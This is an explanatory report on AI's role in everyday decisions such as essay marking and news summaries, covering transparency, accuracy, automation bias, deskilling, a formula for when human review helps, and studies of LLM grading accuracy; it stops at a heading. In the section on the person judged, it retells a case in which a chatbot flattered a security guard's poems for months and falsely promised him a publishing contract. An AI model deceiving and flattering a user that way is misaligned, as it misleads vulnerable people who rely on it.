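# Transparency, accuracy and human judgement when AI takes part in everyday decisions

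## How AI comes to take part in everyday decisions

In an AI-mediated decision, an AI system selects, summarises, scores or recommends something before a person decides, or decides in the person's place. Such decisions are now common. Schools use software that suggests marks for essays or flags work a student may have taken from a chatbot. News sites publish summaries that a program drafted, and people ask chatbots whether to accept a job or how to word a difficult letter. Most of these tools run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing.

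Critics complain that the people affected often cannot find out how a decision was made, that the decisions may contain more errors, and that the person who signs a decision may no longer be the one who made it. Schools, publishers and lawmakers usually respond by keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review, approve or be able to change an AI's output before it takes effect. The worry predates chatbots. Psychologists first raised it about autopilots and other automation, but language models have extended it to work that is mostly reading and writing.

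### How many people use it

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 51% of people across six rich countries use a chatbot every week and 20% turn to AI for advice, based on a survey for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Many people also encounter AI without seeking it out, and 57% had seen or used an AI-written answer in a search engine during the previous week. These figures are uncertain. Simon puts weekly use in the United States at 49%, while Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week. Part of the gap may come from what each survey counted as use.

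Many professionals use AI at work, but far fewer use it for the kinds of decisions this report covers. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 American schoolteachers, 62% had used AI for their work. Only 15% of those users, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. Far more had used it for quizzes and classroom materials. In England, only 12% of teachers had never used AI for schoolwork by late 2025, according to Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*.

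Journalists show the same pattern. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* found that 56% used AI at work at least weekly, but only 16% used it at least monthly to write parts of articles, such as headlines, and 10% to write first drafts. The survey data are from late 2024, so the shares are probably higher now.

### A teacher marks an essay

A secondary-school teacher might have thirty history essays to mark, a marking scheme and a program that suggests marks. The AI's part in the marking begins before she opens the first essay, because someone has to tell the model what makes a good essay.

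*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes how a language model graded students' essays alongside human graders. The researchers sent each essay to the model six times, once for each dimension of quality, so that one score would not affect the next. Each request contained a description of the dimension, two sample essays with suggested scores and the reasons for them, and the essay itself. The model had to return a short justification and then a whole number from 0 to 10. The human graders had trained on the same two samples. When a school buys a marking tool, the supplier may well have chosen the samples, in which case the teacher starts from a standard she has never read.

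*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a tool for teaching assistants on a large undergraduate course. The tool highlights the sentences in an essay that bear on each item of the marking scheme, uses colour to show whether the essay satisfies the item, and offers ready-worded comments that the marker can adopt, edit or dismiss. Some of the marking has therefore happened before the marker decides what to do with the comments. The highlighting has drawn attention to some sentences and away from others, and the marker has seen the tool's verdict before forming their own.

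*Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026) describes a school writing platform where a model rates a draft and lists suggestions. The teacher then checks the suggestions against the draft, adjusts their tone, deletes what does not fit, adds what is missing and gives a rating. This could take a conscientious teacher as long as marking from scratch, though a hurried teacher could just press "accept".

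*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) points out that human markers compare borderline cases and revise the scheme when unexpected answers turn up, whereas simple AI graders often mark each answer with no memory of earlier ones. If the fourth and the twenty-seventh essay are equally good but come back with different suggested marks, the teacher will notice only if she reads both closely. She will probably have to work out her own habits for grading with AI. Malek Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that, in a Gallup survey of 2,069 American teachers in February and March 2026, 58% received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

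### An editor publishes a summary

A reporter at a local newspaper files a 1,200-word article on a council's plan to close two libraries, and the editor has a language model draft a three-point summary to run above it. The model keeps three of the article's perhaps thirty facts. It puts the money saved first and leaves out the petition against the closures. Its draft also determines whether the summary says "merge" or "close", and whether it attributes claims to the council.

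The editor checks the three points against the article, corrects a figure and publishes. This works reasonably well for catching errors in the points but badly for catching omissions, because a missing fact isn't there to be checked. The editor would notice that the petition should have been included only by repeating the selection, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 records on AI, journalism and accountability, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) divide editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what appears), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge count as legitimate) and responsibility (who must answer for the outcome). The library editor still decides whether the summary appears and still answers for it, but a model has selected the facts most readers will learn. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that newsrooms seldom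 adopt such a shift as policy, and that it happens through routine, as drafts in the institution's own voice arrive in the ordinary workflow. This is their interpretation of the literature, and they do not measure how often editors approve drafts with little scrutiny.

### From source to decider

In both cases, the machine could make more or less of the decision. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) summarises a classic engineering scale of ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and acts alone. The levels in between include systems that suggest a single option, systems that act once a person approves, and systems that give the person a limited time to object. For marking and editing, three broad positions are enough, and they differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

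| Position of the AI | The teacher | The editor | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Asks which errors are common in essays on this topic, then marks alone | Asks for background on library funding, then writes the summary | No mark and no summary exist |
| Recommender | Sees a suggested 7 and enters a mark | Receives a draft and approves or changes it | The suggestion waits |
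| Decider, with a person who may object | Has until Friday to change a 7 that the program has entered | Can stop a summary that will otherwise appear with the article | The AI's output stands |

"Human in the loop" can describe both of the last two rows, so the phrase alone reveals little about who decides. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) draws the line more sharply, by asking first whether the person or the AI holds the decision and only then how much the other contributes. (Laws on automated decisions draw lines of their own.)

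Some designs fit more than one row of the table. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) proposes one human and one machine rater for each essay, with a human moderator to resolve large gaps, and describes the final decision as human. When the two ratings are close, though, the moderator has no gap to resolve, and the machine's rating presumably counts as a second examiner's would. Practice can also shift to a lower row while the formal arrangement stays the same. A teacher who approves thirty suggested marks in four minutes formally makes the decisions, but her approval has become much the same as not objecting.

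How much autonomy people would give AI depends on the kind of work. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 answers from software developers about how much autonomy they would allow AI in particular tasks. In 26% of the answers, the developer would let AI decide and proceed without required approval. For design and for work with other people, developers would typically accept at most decision support, citing doubts about the AI's judgement and empathy, and about accountability. These are stated preferences from one technical profession, and people may act differently under a deadline.

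### How a language model produces a mark or a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings called weights. Developers first adjust the weights so that the model predicts existing text well, then adjust them further so that it is more likely to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

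A model produces a mark the same way it produces a sentence. Suppose that, given the instructions, the sample essays and the student's essay, the model assigns a probability of 55% to "7", 30% to "6" and 15% to "8". Many systems draw at random in roughly those proportions, so a second request about the same essay can return a different mark. With these invented figures, two requests would return different marks more than half the time (1 − 0.55² − 0.30² − 0.15² = 0.585). An operator can remove most of this variation by making the program always choose the most likely token, but a teacher who sees only the 7 still won't know that 6 had a probability of 30%.

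The model also writes the library summary one token at a time. The article is part of the input and strongly influences what the model writes, so most summaries are broadly right. But the basic procedure does not check finished sentences against the article, though developers can add a step that does. A fluent summary can therefore contain a hallucination, an invented statement such as a quotation from a councillor who never spoke.

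A model also produces the explanation of its mark by predicting likely text, and the result resembles the comments that examiners write. If the model gave the mark first, the explanation cannot have caused it. If the explanation came first, as in the essay-grading study above, it became part of the input and may have influenced the mark, but other features of the essay influenced it too. For example, a long essay might gain an extra mark for its length while the explanation mentions only its "clear structure". A teacher could test this by padding the essay with empty sentences and asking the model to mark it again, but a teacher with thirty essays is unlikely to do so.

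*CHiLLER* (2026), which presents a system for grading short answers on a university's own computers, calls the explanations that grading systems give for their grades "often unfaithful". It adds that suppliers of closed models give no access to the weights. A school using such a model therefore cannot apply the methods that trace an output back to the parts of the input that shaped it, and the teacher can rely only on the system's explanation.

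### Three separate losses

The critics' complaints concern three different qualities of a decision, and a decision can lack any one of them while keeping the other two.

Transparency is the extent to which people affected by a decision can find out how it was reached, including whether AI took part and how much of the decision it made. Suppose the essay receives a 7, and two experienced examiners, marking independently, also give it a 7. The teacher has read the essay and stands behind the mark, but when the student asks why it is not an 8, the teacher can say only that 7 seemed right. The program's justification would fit an 8 just as well, and nobody can find out what produced the mark, so the mark is accurate but not transparent.

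A decision or statement is accurate when it agrees with the facts or, where there is no fact of the matter, with a stated expert standard. An essay has no true mark, so the two examiners had to supply the standard. Suppose the newspaper states that a language model drafted the summary from the article below and chose its three points, and the editor has thought carefully about whether those points are the right ones. If the summary says that the council has closed the libraries when the article says the council will vote in March, that sentence is false even though readers know where it came from.

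Judgement means weighing reasons in a case that no rule settles, and answering for the result. The reporter's article names a librarian whom a councillor has accused, without proof, of mishandling money. The model's draft leaves the name out. This was a good decision, which a thoughtful editor would probably have made too, and the note to readers is as full as before. But the editor who signed off on the draft only skimmed it, and didn't weigh the decision because they never noticed there was one to make.

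Fixing one loss can leave the others in place. The label did not correct the false sentence about the vote, and a more accurate model might even make it easier to sign without reading.

### The person who checks

Whether a human in the loop prevents any of these losses depends on what that person does with the output. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, as when the teacher enters the suggested 7 for an essay she would have given a 4, and errors of omission, as when she misses a copied paragraph because the software didn't flag it.

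Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Counting how often people agree with the machine doesn't reveal either one, and a high rate of agreement can look like sensible trust in a good tool even when both are present. Suppose a program suggests 100 marks, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and a teacher accepts 96 and replaces 4 with her own. If only 2 of the 4 she replaces were wrong, she has accepted 8 of the 10 errors and rejected 2 right marks. If she corrects the 2 wrong marks but replaces the 2 right ones with wrong ones, the class ends up with 10 wrong marks, as many as it would have had without her. To measure overreliance, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong, and everyday records seldom include this.

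Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after a period of relying on a tool, takes longer to appear. A teacher might mark well with a program's suggestions for two years and then find, when the system is down, that her own marks are inconsistent. Nothing may seem wrong before then, because the program's marks may have been good throughout. The same loss would make her worse at reviewing the program's marks, since she needs her own sense of what a 7 looks like to notice when the program is wrong.

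## The arguments that delegation has a cost, and the replies

People delegated decisions long before AI. Professors have assistants mark student work, and editors run agency copy that nobody in the newsroom has checked. A critic of AI-mediated decisions therefore has to show that delegating to a model has drawbacks that these older arrangements lack, or has worse ones. Most of the arguments for this are older than language models, and so are some of the best replies.

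### Who really decides

The argument about transparency starts from the premise that people who decide about others owe them an account of how they decided. A teacher who relies on a language model can't give a full account, because she can't trace a mark back through the model's workings and may not know how much the model determined before she saw the essay. On this view, delegation deprives the student of an account the school owes them, even when the mark is right.

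*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best, and the boss can always overrule the subordinate. If she has learned enough, she picks the project she prefers and holds both kinds of authority. If she has learned nothing, and their interests are not too far apart, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority over the choice, although the boss still has formal authority.

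Approving drafts blindly can be sensible, as an invented example shows. Suppose an editor has time to study three stories in ten, and a summary she chooses herself is worth 1 to her. The model drafts a summary of every story, and its drafts are worth 0.8 to her on average. If she approves the drafts for the seven stories she hasn't studied, her average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. (This is Aghion and Tirole's formula for the boss's payoff, without the term for her effort.) If she refused to publish a summary without studying the story, her average would be 0.3. She is therefore better off approving the seven drafts unchecked, which gives the model real authority over 70% of the summaries.

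Real authority passes to subordinates when the boss has too much to supervise or when decisions can't wait. In a university example from a footnote by Aghion and Tirole, outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the finished thesis arrives usually have to accept it. A teacher who opens thirty essays and thirty suggested marks on Sunday night is not in a much better position to reject the marks. Delegation also has a benefit in the model, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect the boss to overrule them less. A marking program has no initiative to encourage, so the school's only gain from giving up control is the time it saves.

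Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. Park gave several models 20 business decisions with two options each, and varied the circumstances, for example by adding a crisis or pressure from competitors. Park could test one model both before and after alignment, the training by which a supplier steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After alignment, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it good reason to. A customer can rewrite the instructions but can't undo the training, so some of the priorities in a recommendation are the supplier's. Sorrentino and colleagues describe how authority moves in a similar way from newsrooms to suppliers and platforms. They add that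 duties of transparency depend on who has authority, so nobody can work out what a newspaper should disclose until they know who decided what.

The best reply is that human judgement is opaque too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. An examiner who writes "lacks structure" may know just as little about why she gave a 6. A school can at least test a machine by submitting the same essay fifty times, changing the name at the top, or swapping two paragraphs, whereas an examiner would recognise the essay the second time. Park's own evidence comes from repeated runs of this kind, and no researcher could put a board of directors through the same scenario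 before and after its training.

This reply addresses the opacity of the model better than the ignorance of the person who signs. The school or the supplier has to run the tests, since a student can't, and they show how a program behaves across many essays. They don't show the teacher which parts of a particular mark she decided. For approval to be substantive, according to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), the person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and have real power to override the recommendation or escalate it. A school can arrange this without making the model easier to understand, though it would have to give the teacher more time.

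### Errors that read well

Readers often treat clumsy writing as a sign of error. A bad translation reads awkwardly, and a student who hasn't understood the topic tends to write vaguely about it. A language model writes an invented quotation in the same even prose as a real one, so readers lose that sign. Many schools and newsrooms also use the same few models, so an error that one model tends to make can turn up wherever that model is used. Critics conclude that delegation lets more errors through and spreads them further.

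Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI gives an illusion of accuracy, which encourages people to hand over thinking they should do themselves. Melbourne Law School's *AI in journalism and democracy* reports that the researchers Jake Goldenfein, Fan Yang and Daniel Angus warn that opaque, pattern-matching systems bring errors into journalism and make verification harder.

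A shared model can repeat the same error wherever it is used. Suppose 100 schools each receive an unusual essay, such as a history answer written as a dialogue, and each school's examiner has a 10% chance of marking it too low. If the examiners err independently, about ten schools will get it wrong. If all 100 schools instead use one model, and there is a 10% chance that it undervalues dialogues, either every school gets it wrong or none does. The average is still ten, but a student with a bad mark can no longer count on a second school or a second marking to correct it. Similarly, a reporter who finds the same wrong date in three summaries may take it for confirmation when all three came from one model. However, an error that appears everywhere is easier to notice, and the supplier can fix it everywhere at once, which is easier than correcting the different blind spots of 100 examiners.

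The strongest evidence on the other side predates chatbots by decades. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple formulas on the same cases. Some predicted how students would do at college, others whether prisoners would reoffend. In nearly all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

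Many of these formulas did little more than add up a few scores with fixed weights. They outperformed experts largely because they were consistent, while an expert might weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Human markers are inconsistent in the same way, and they also disagree with one another. A critic who counts a model's errors therefore has to count the examiner's errors on the same essays before concluding that delegation made anything worse.

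But language models are very different from Meehl's formulas. Researchers fitted the formulas to known outcomes, such as whether a prisoner reoffended, and an essay has no such outcome. A formula also always returns the same answer for the same case, which many language models don't. And anyone could check a formula by hand, so schools that adopted one would have gained transparency as well as accuracy. Meehl's record is good evidence that expert judgement is easy to outperform in many fields, but each language model still has to be shown to do so in its own test.

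Human review can also make decisions less accurate. Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, if a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Science* in 1989 that experts who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions and made more wrong corrections than right ones.

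### The skill of the person who watches

Bainbridge (1983), a British psychologist, explained in "Ironies of Automation" why the person who is supposed to correct a machine may be badly prepared to do it. She was writing about industrial control rooms. Designers there automated what they could and left the operator with whatever remained, often without much thought for how the operator would manage. What remained was to watch whether the system was working and, if it wasn't, to call someone more experienced or take over. Her argument has a simple structure:

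1. Automation handles the ordinary cases and leaves a person to notice and deal with the failures.
2. Noticing failures and dealing with them takes skill, and people keep up their skill by handling ordinary cases.
3. So automation wears away a skill that it still depends on.

The irony grows as the system improves, because a more reliable system gives operators less practice and leaves them harder failures to handle. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) looks back on the article and restates its point that people without the skill to monitor a system wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for.

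Schools may have most reason to worry about how this problem affects new teachers. A teacher who has been marking for twenty years judges the program's suggestions by her own standard, which may last for some time, but a trainee who has only ever reviewed suggested marks may not have developed one. Bainbridge's operator could call someone more experienced, but after a generation of assisted marking, a school might no longer have anyone with that experience.

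Defenders of automation can reply that teachers have more time than plant operators. An operator may have seconds to take over a plant, while a teacher can put an essay aside, reread the marking scheme and ask a colleague. Organisations can also arrange practice. Airlines send pilots to simulators, and a history department could mark every tenth essay without the tool. Finally, people can lose some skills without much harm, as most adults have with long division. This last point holds where nobody needs the skill any more, but teachers still need theirs to review the program's marks. Bainbridge's argument can't establish how quickly that skill fades, which has to be measured in experiments.

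### Decisions whose reasons matter

Some critics would object to delegation even if nobody lost any skill and the program's marks were as good as the teacher's, because they think the reasons behind a mark or an edit matter as well as the result. A teacher marking thirty essays may discover that half the class has confused the causes of a war with the events that came before it, and change Thursday's lesson. Two examiners who argue over a borderline essay are also settling what their department means by a good one. An editor who chose to leave out the accused librarian's name can explain that choice if the councillor rings up to complain. None of this has to happen when a model produces the same marks and summary, so these critics think that comparing results alone misses part of the work's purpose.

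Hartzog and Silbey extend this argument from single decisions to institutions, meaning the shared norms and roles that organise a field such as education. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" because, in their account, AI erodes expertise, isolates people, and removes the moments when people reflect, disagree and change the rules. They say these effects follow from using AI as designed, so better intentions won't prevent them.

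Hartzog and Silbey argue that people trust academic knowledge because others whose judgement they trust have reviewed it, through peer review, appointments and exams. If a machine does the reviewing, people lose that reason to trust it, however good the output. Students who offload their thinking also miss the practice that builds expertise, and researchers who rely on AI tools may drift towards questions with numerical answers. Hartzog and Silbey also argue that journalism depends on knowing which questions to ask and having the courage to ask them. Reporters risk angering powerful people and tell readers things they would rather not hear, while a program has nothing at stake. Easily produced machine text also uses up readers' attention, so fewer of them notice a correction.

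Some of the article's claims about what AI can do, such as that it rarely produces original ideas, are outdated, but the argument about courage and trust doesn't depend on them. A more serious weakness is that Hartzog and Silbey count every result against AI. When a system is wrong, staff have to repair the damage, and when it is right, they become less skilled and less valued. Under that argument, no trial could show a school that a particular tool did no harm. The article also includes a milder reading, which a footnote credits to the legal scholar Ari Waldman, that AI may shift human judgement from people with expertise in the field to people with expertise in coding more than it replaces that judgement.

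Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote the most direct reply. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Perlman asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind universities and newspapers as they ought to work, but real ones often fall short. Many students get two lines of comment three weeks after they hand in an essay, and some towns have no reporter. Perlman makes the same point about law, where someone who can't afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

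In a review of both papers for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Paul Horwitz (2026) reads the dispute as being about how to treat risk. Perlman weighs costs against benefits, tool by tool. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution, because a society can't easily rebuild an institution it has lost. Horwitz finds the question about comparison somewhat beside the point, since Hartzog and Silbey's article is about how institutions work from the inside. But he also suspects that the decline of institutions began before AI and that AI is speeding it up.

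Perlman's question greatly weakens the prediction that AI will destroy universities and the press, because Hartzog and Silbey haven't measured how much of the decline AI has caused. It does less to weaken the claim that reasons matter. A teacher whose school never gave her time to think about the class's essays has little to lose by delegating the marking, but a teacher who uses the marking to plan her lessons would lose something that a test of the program's accuracy wouldn't detect.

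### The person who is judged

The discussion so far has been about risks to the teacher's or editor's judgement. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually concentrates on such operators and neglects the people who have to live with the decision. Ji argues that people subject to an important decision need room to understand it, question it and help reshape it. An AI system can take away that room even when the professional reviews its output well, because the system helps to define what the decision is about, for instance by treating merit as a score and need as a predicted cost.

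Computer scientists have tried to help the person being judged by offering "recourse", which means telling people what they could change to get a different result. A student might learn that two more sources would have turned the 7 into an 8. Ji considers this a major advance but thinks it starts too late, because the student learns how to raise the grade but still has no way to ask whether counting sources is a sensible way to judge a history essay.

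The problem also arises with personal advice, where there may be no professional involved. Ji retells the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and named a place in his town where he could meet an agent. When nobody came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji calls the case extreme, but uses it to show how a system can make a future look real and within reach. People with few trusted advisers and little room for error have the most to lose, because they have less to compare the advice with.

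One reply is that people judged by other people often could not object either. Candidates in a national exam rarely meet the examiner, and many receive only a number. A program could give each candidate a written explanation and a second marking within minutes, which no exam board could afford to do with human examiners. Ji's paper is also philosophical and does not measure whether people question AI-mediated decisions less than other decisions. It deals with choices that shape a life, so it applies weakly to one homework essay and much more strongly to an exam that decides who goes to university.

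The reply is right that machines could make decisions easier to question. But a student who spots a mistake in the explanation still needs someone with the power to change the mark and a duty to listen, and a second marking by the same program does not provide that.

### When review adds errors

Even if accuracy is the only goal, the value of a review depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many correct outputs she makes wrong. A small model shows how this balance changes as the AI improves.

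Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones. The errors she misses make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs. The right outputs make up 1 − *e* of the total, and she spoils a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. After review, then:

final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

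Without review, the error rate is *e*. Comparing this with the error rate after review shows that review helps only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which means the reviewer must remove more errors than she adds.

Suppose a marking program gets 10% of marks wrong, and a teacher who reviews its marks corrects 40% of the errors but changes 3% of the right marks to wrong ones. Out of 1,000 marks, 100 are wrong and she corrects 40 of them, which leaves 60. She also spoils 27 of the 900 right marks, so 87 are wrong after her review. The review reduces the error rate from 10% to 8.7%, perhaps less than the school expected.

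Suppose a better program gets only 2% of the marks wrong, and the teacher catches 20% of the errors and again spoils 3% of the right marks. She corrects 4 of the 20 wrong marks and spoils about 29 of the 980 right ones, so the error rate rises from 2% to 4.5%. Even if she caught all 20 errors, the 29 marks she spoiled would leave the class worse off than with the program alone. If she caught only 20% of the errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about 0.4% of the right marks to lower the error rate.

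| AI's error rate without review | After review, if the reviewer catches 40% of errors | After review, if the reviewer catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| 7% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| 2% | 4.1% | 4.5% |

The table assumes that the reviewer spoils 3% of right outputs. Rearranging the condition shows that review helps only when *e* is greater than *f* / (*d* + *f*), which is about 7% for a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of right marks. So a habit of review that improved a mediocre program's marks can make the marks less accurate after the school buys a better program, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right marks to spoil. A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so she wastes her time but doesn't change the accuracy.

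The formula is true by definition when it is used to count errors after the fact, but a school that uses it to predict the results of a different program has to make assumptions. The main one is that *d* and *f* stay the same when *e* changes. This is doubtful, because people probably look less hard for errors that seldom occur and may also make fewer changes to a tool they trust. The real values have to come from experiments, which show that reviewers miss many errors.

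The formula also treats every output as either right or wrong and every error as equally bad. An essay marked 7 that should have been a 6 counts as much as an invented quotation. An editor who catches one invented quotation but introduces three harmless inaccuracies has raised the error rate, yet most newspapers would still want her there. Some of the essay marks a teacher seems to make worse may also be borderline cases in which a different expert would have agreed with her.

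The model leaves out fairness. The 60 errors that the first teacher missed might be spread evenly over the year group or fall mostly on students writing in their second language, and the result would be 8.7% either way. It also leaves out accountability, since a mark can be right when nobody is prepared to answer for it, and the right to be heard. A student who wrote a history answer as a dialogue on purpose may deserve the chance to explain why, even if hearing such explanations makes the marks slightly less accurate overall. A school with the 2% program would dismiss the reviewer if it cared only about accuracy, but if it also thought it owed its students a hearing, it would keep her and might ask her to spend her time on the students who object instead of on all 1,000 marks.

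## How accurate AI marks, cheating detectors and news answers are

How much a human reviewer can add depends first on how often the AI is wrong on its own. Researchers measure this by giving a system work that experts have already judged, or questions with known answers, and counting the differences. Each result applies to the models tested at that date, and newer models may do better. The result also depends on who set the standard, which matters most in marking because expert markers often disagree.

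### Marking essays

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (May 2026) describes a test on 761 essays that psychology students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan submitted for assessment between 2022 and 2025. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays and compared the results with the universities' own moderated marks. The AI chose the same degree class as the examiners for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. A degree class is a broad band, such as a first (70 or more out of 100) or an upper second (60 to 69).

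The researchers tried prompts ranging from a single sentence to a full marking scheme with the expected spread of marks, and used the version that worked best for each model, so careless instructions don't explain the result.

The gap between the universities is harder to interpret. The researchers suspect it comes from the spread of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. In a hypothetical department where 65 of 100 essays earn an upper second, a program that gave every essay an upper second would get 65 right without reading any of them. If the essays fell evenly into four classes, the same program would get 25 right. A 63% match could therefore be impressive or worthless, depending on how many essays fell in the most common class.

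The models' marks leaned towards the middle. On average, every model gave several points less than examiners to essays the examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to essays they had marked at 50. AI and examiners agreed best between the upper 50s and the low 60s. A marker who can't tell a good essay from an excellent one will make smaller errors on average by staying near the middle, so this habit can look acceptable when only the average error is reported. But students at either end may get the wrong grade, such as an upper second for a first-class essay or a pass for one that should fail.

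All three models also gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complicated sentences, which often have little to do with academic quality. Each model gave an essay the same or a similar mark when the researchers submitted it again. The models' marks were also much closer to each other's than to the examiners', so if a university used a second model to check the first, it would often get the same wrong mark.

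Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which researchers gave 50 undergraduate bioscience essays to two versions of ChatGPT, with seven marking criteria and four prompts. The AI again raised the marks of weak essays and lowered those of strong ones. In one case it differed from the human marker by 40 marks out of 100. The marks for individual criteria did not fit the human ones well, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so the overall marks were fairly close on average. A student could therefore get a reasonable overall mark but be misled about whether to work on structure or evidence.

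Some models are also less consistent than the ones in the psychology test. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, each grade 180 graduate reading reports three times. They used the setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely token. Each model's ranking of the students still changed between runs, moderately for Grok and a good deal more for GPT-oss.

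Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models could find the weak reports. Teaching assistants had given 29 of the 180 reports a B or lower. A random ranking would put about 40% of those 29 in its bottom 40%. GPT-oss did about as well as chance, putting 31% to 48% of them there, and Grok put 48% to 55% there. But only one assistant had graded each report, so some of the 29 may have deserved a higher grade.

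Grok gave different grades when the researchers had it grade 50 reports in one continuous conversation than when they started a new session for each report. A teacher who pastes thirty essays into one chat may therefore give the last student a different grade than the same essay would have received on its own.

### Marking an exam with a model answer

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, got much better results with a different kind of work. They used a practical exam in computer vision, the branch of computing that deals with images, taken by 570 students. The students wrote code for three questions worth 35 points, and two people independently marked every paper. The researchers then tried 171 configurations, each combining a model, instructions and settings. The standard prompt included a reference solution and a breakdown of the points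 for each part of the answer.

The study measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points between the AI's mark and the average of the two human marks. The best configuration used Gemini 3 Flash and had an error of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human markers differed from each other by 2.61 points on average. Picking the best of 171 configurations makes its error look slightly smaller than it really is, but five others also had errors below 2.61.

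The reference solution probably accounts for part of the difference from the essay tests, since nobody can write one for a history essay in the same sense. When the researchers removed the solution from the prompt of a cheaper Gemini model, its marks went from an average of 1.8 points too low to an average of 3.3 points too high.

Good results also depended on wording that a teacher might change without thinking much about it. The researchers added an opening that told the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score, and never to give partial credit if the task did not run correctly. With this opening, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) erred by 8 points or more. Three effectively stopped marking, and two of those gave every student about zero. When the researchers tested only the sentence about partial credit on three models,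 two stopped marking.

| Marker | Error with the neutral opening | Error with the harsh opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open-weight) | 7.49 | 20.29 |

All errors in the table are in points out of 35. The closed models became too severe but kept marking.

The sentence contradicts the marking scheme, which awards points for partly correct work. An examiner given the same instructions would probably ask which to follow. Some models followed both, in different places. Habibullah and colleagues checked a sample of zero marks from two models by hand, and found that the explanation listed partial credit for 20% of one model's zeros and 43% of the other's. A teacher who imported only the scores into a spreadsheet, without reading the comments, would miss this.

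The researchers repeated the test on a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks were again closer to the human average than the two human markers' marks were to each other. The harsh opening made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate. It made the other seven more accurate, because they had been too generous and the harshness offset this. The open-weight models that did well on the first exam were no more likely than the others to do well on this one. A school therefore has to test a marking tool on its own papers, and again whenever anyone edits the instructions, rather than rely on somebody else's test.

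### When the examiners disagree

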